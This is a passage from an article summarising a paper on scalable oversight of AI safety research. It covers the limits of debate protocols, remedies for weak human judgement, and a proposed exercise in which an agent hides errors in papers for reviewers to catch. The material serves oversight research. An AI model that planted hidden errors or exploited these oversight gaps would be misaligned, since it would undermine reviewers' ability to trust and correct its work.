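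Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing debate protocols don't solve this problem because they assume that the answers to smaller questions are simple to combine. In the example with 99 papers, both debaters accept from the start that a majority of sound papers settles the claim. A safety assessment has to combine probabilities whose errors depend on one another, and judging that dependence is itself a fuzzy task. Irving's rule doesn't require independent errors, but if one misconception affected most of the answers in a debate, the errors would exceed any small ε.

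### Remedies and how to test them

The simplest remedies improve human judgement directly. A developer can select and train reviewers, require agents to point out their important decisions, or have experts revise their opinions through structured discussion. Bowkis and colleagues expect these steps to help but not to be enough.

Debate and similar protocols could still be useful if the smaller questions they produce are easier to judge than the original one, even if those questions remain fuzzy. The alternative is to train agents on a related task that people can check, and hope that they also improve on the real one. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests before designing a new one. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent learns to predict a bad measure. Confirming that the skill carries over also requires some way to judge the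 new test.

The paper points to diagrams from safety engineering as a way to combine evidence. These record how each conclusion depends on others, but can show only the connections that someone has recognised. The paper also proposes having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to check. A second agent would try to predict the conclusions of the original research from these studies, and better predictions would earn a higher score. This would leave fewer results to combine, but studies that reproduced a shared mistake in the original research would also score well.

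Researchers can test some of these remedies now on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't. The experts' answers would show whether a protocol helped the non-experts. Completed research that is too recent to appear in an agent's training data could serve the same purpose. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with an agent's help. This would measure how often reviewers miss planted errors, though errors that arise from training on human approval may be harder to find.
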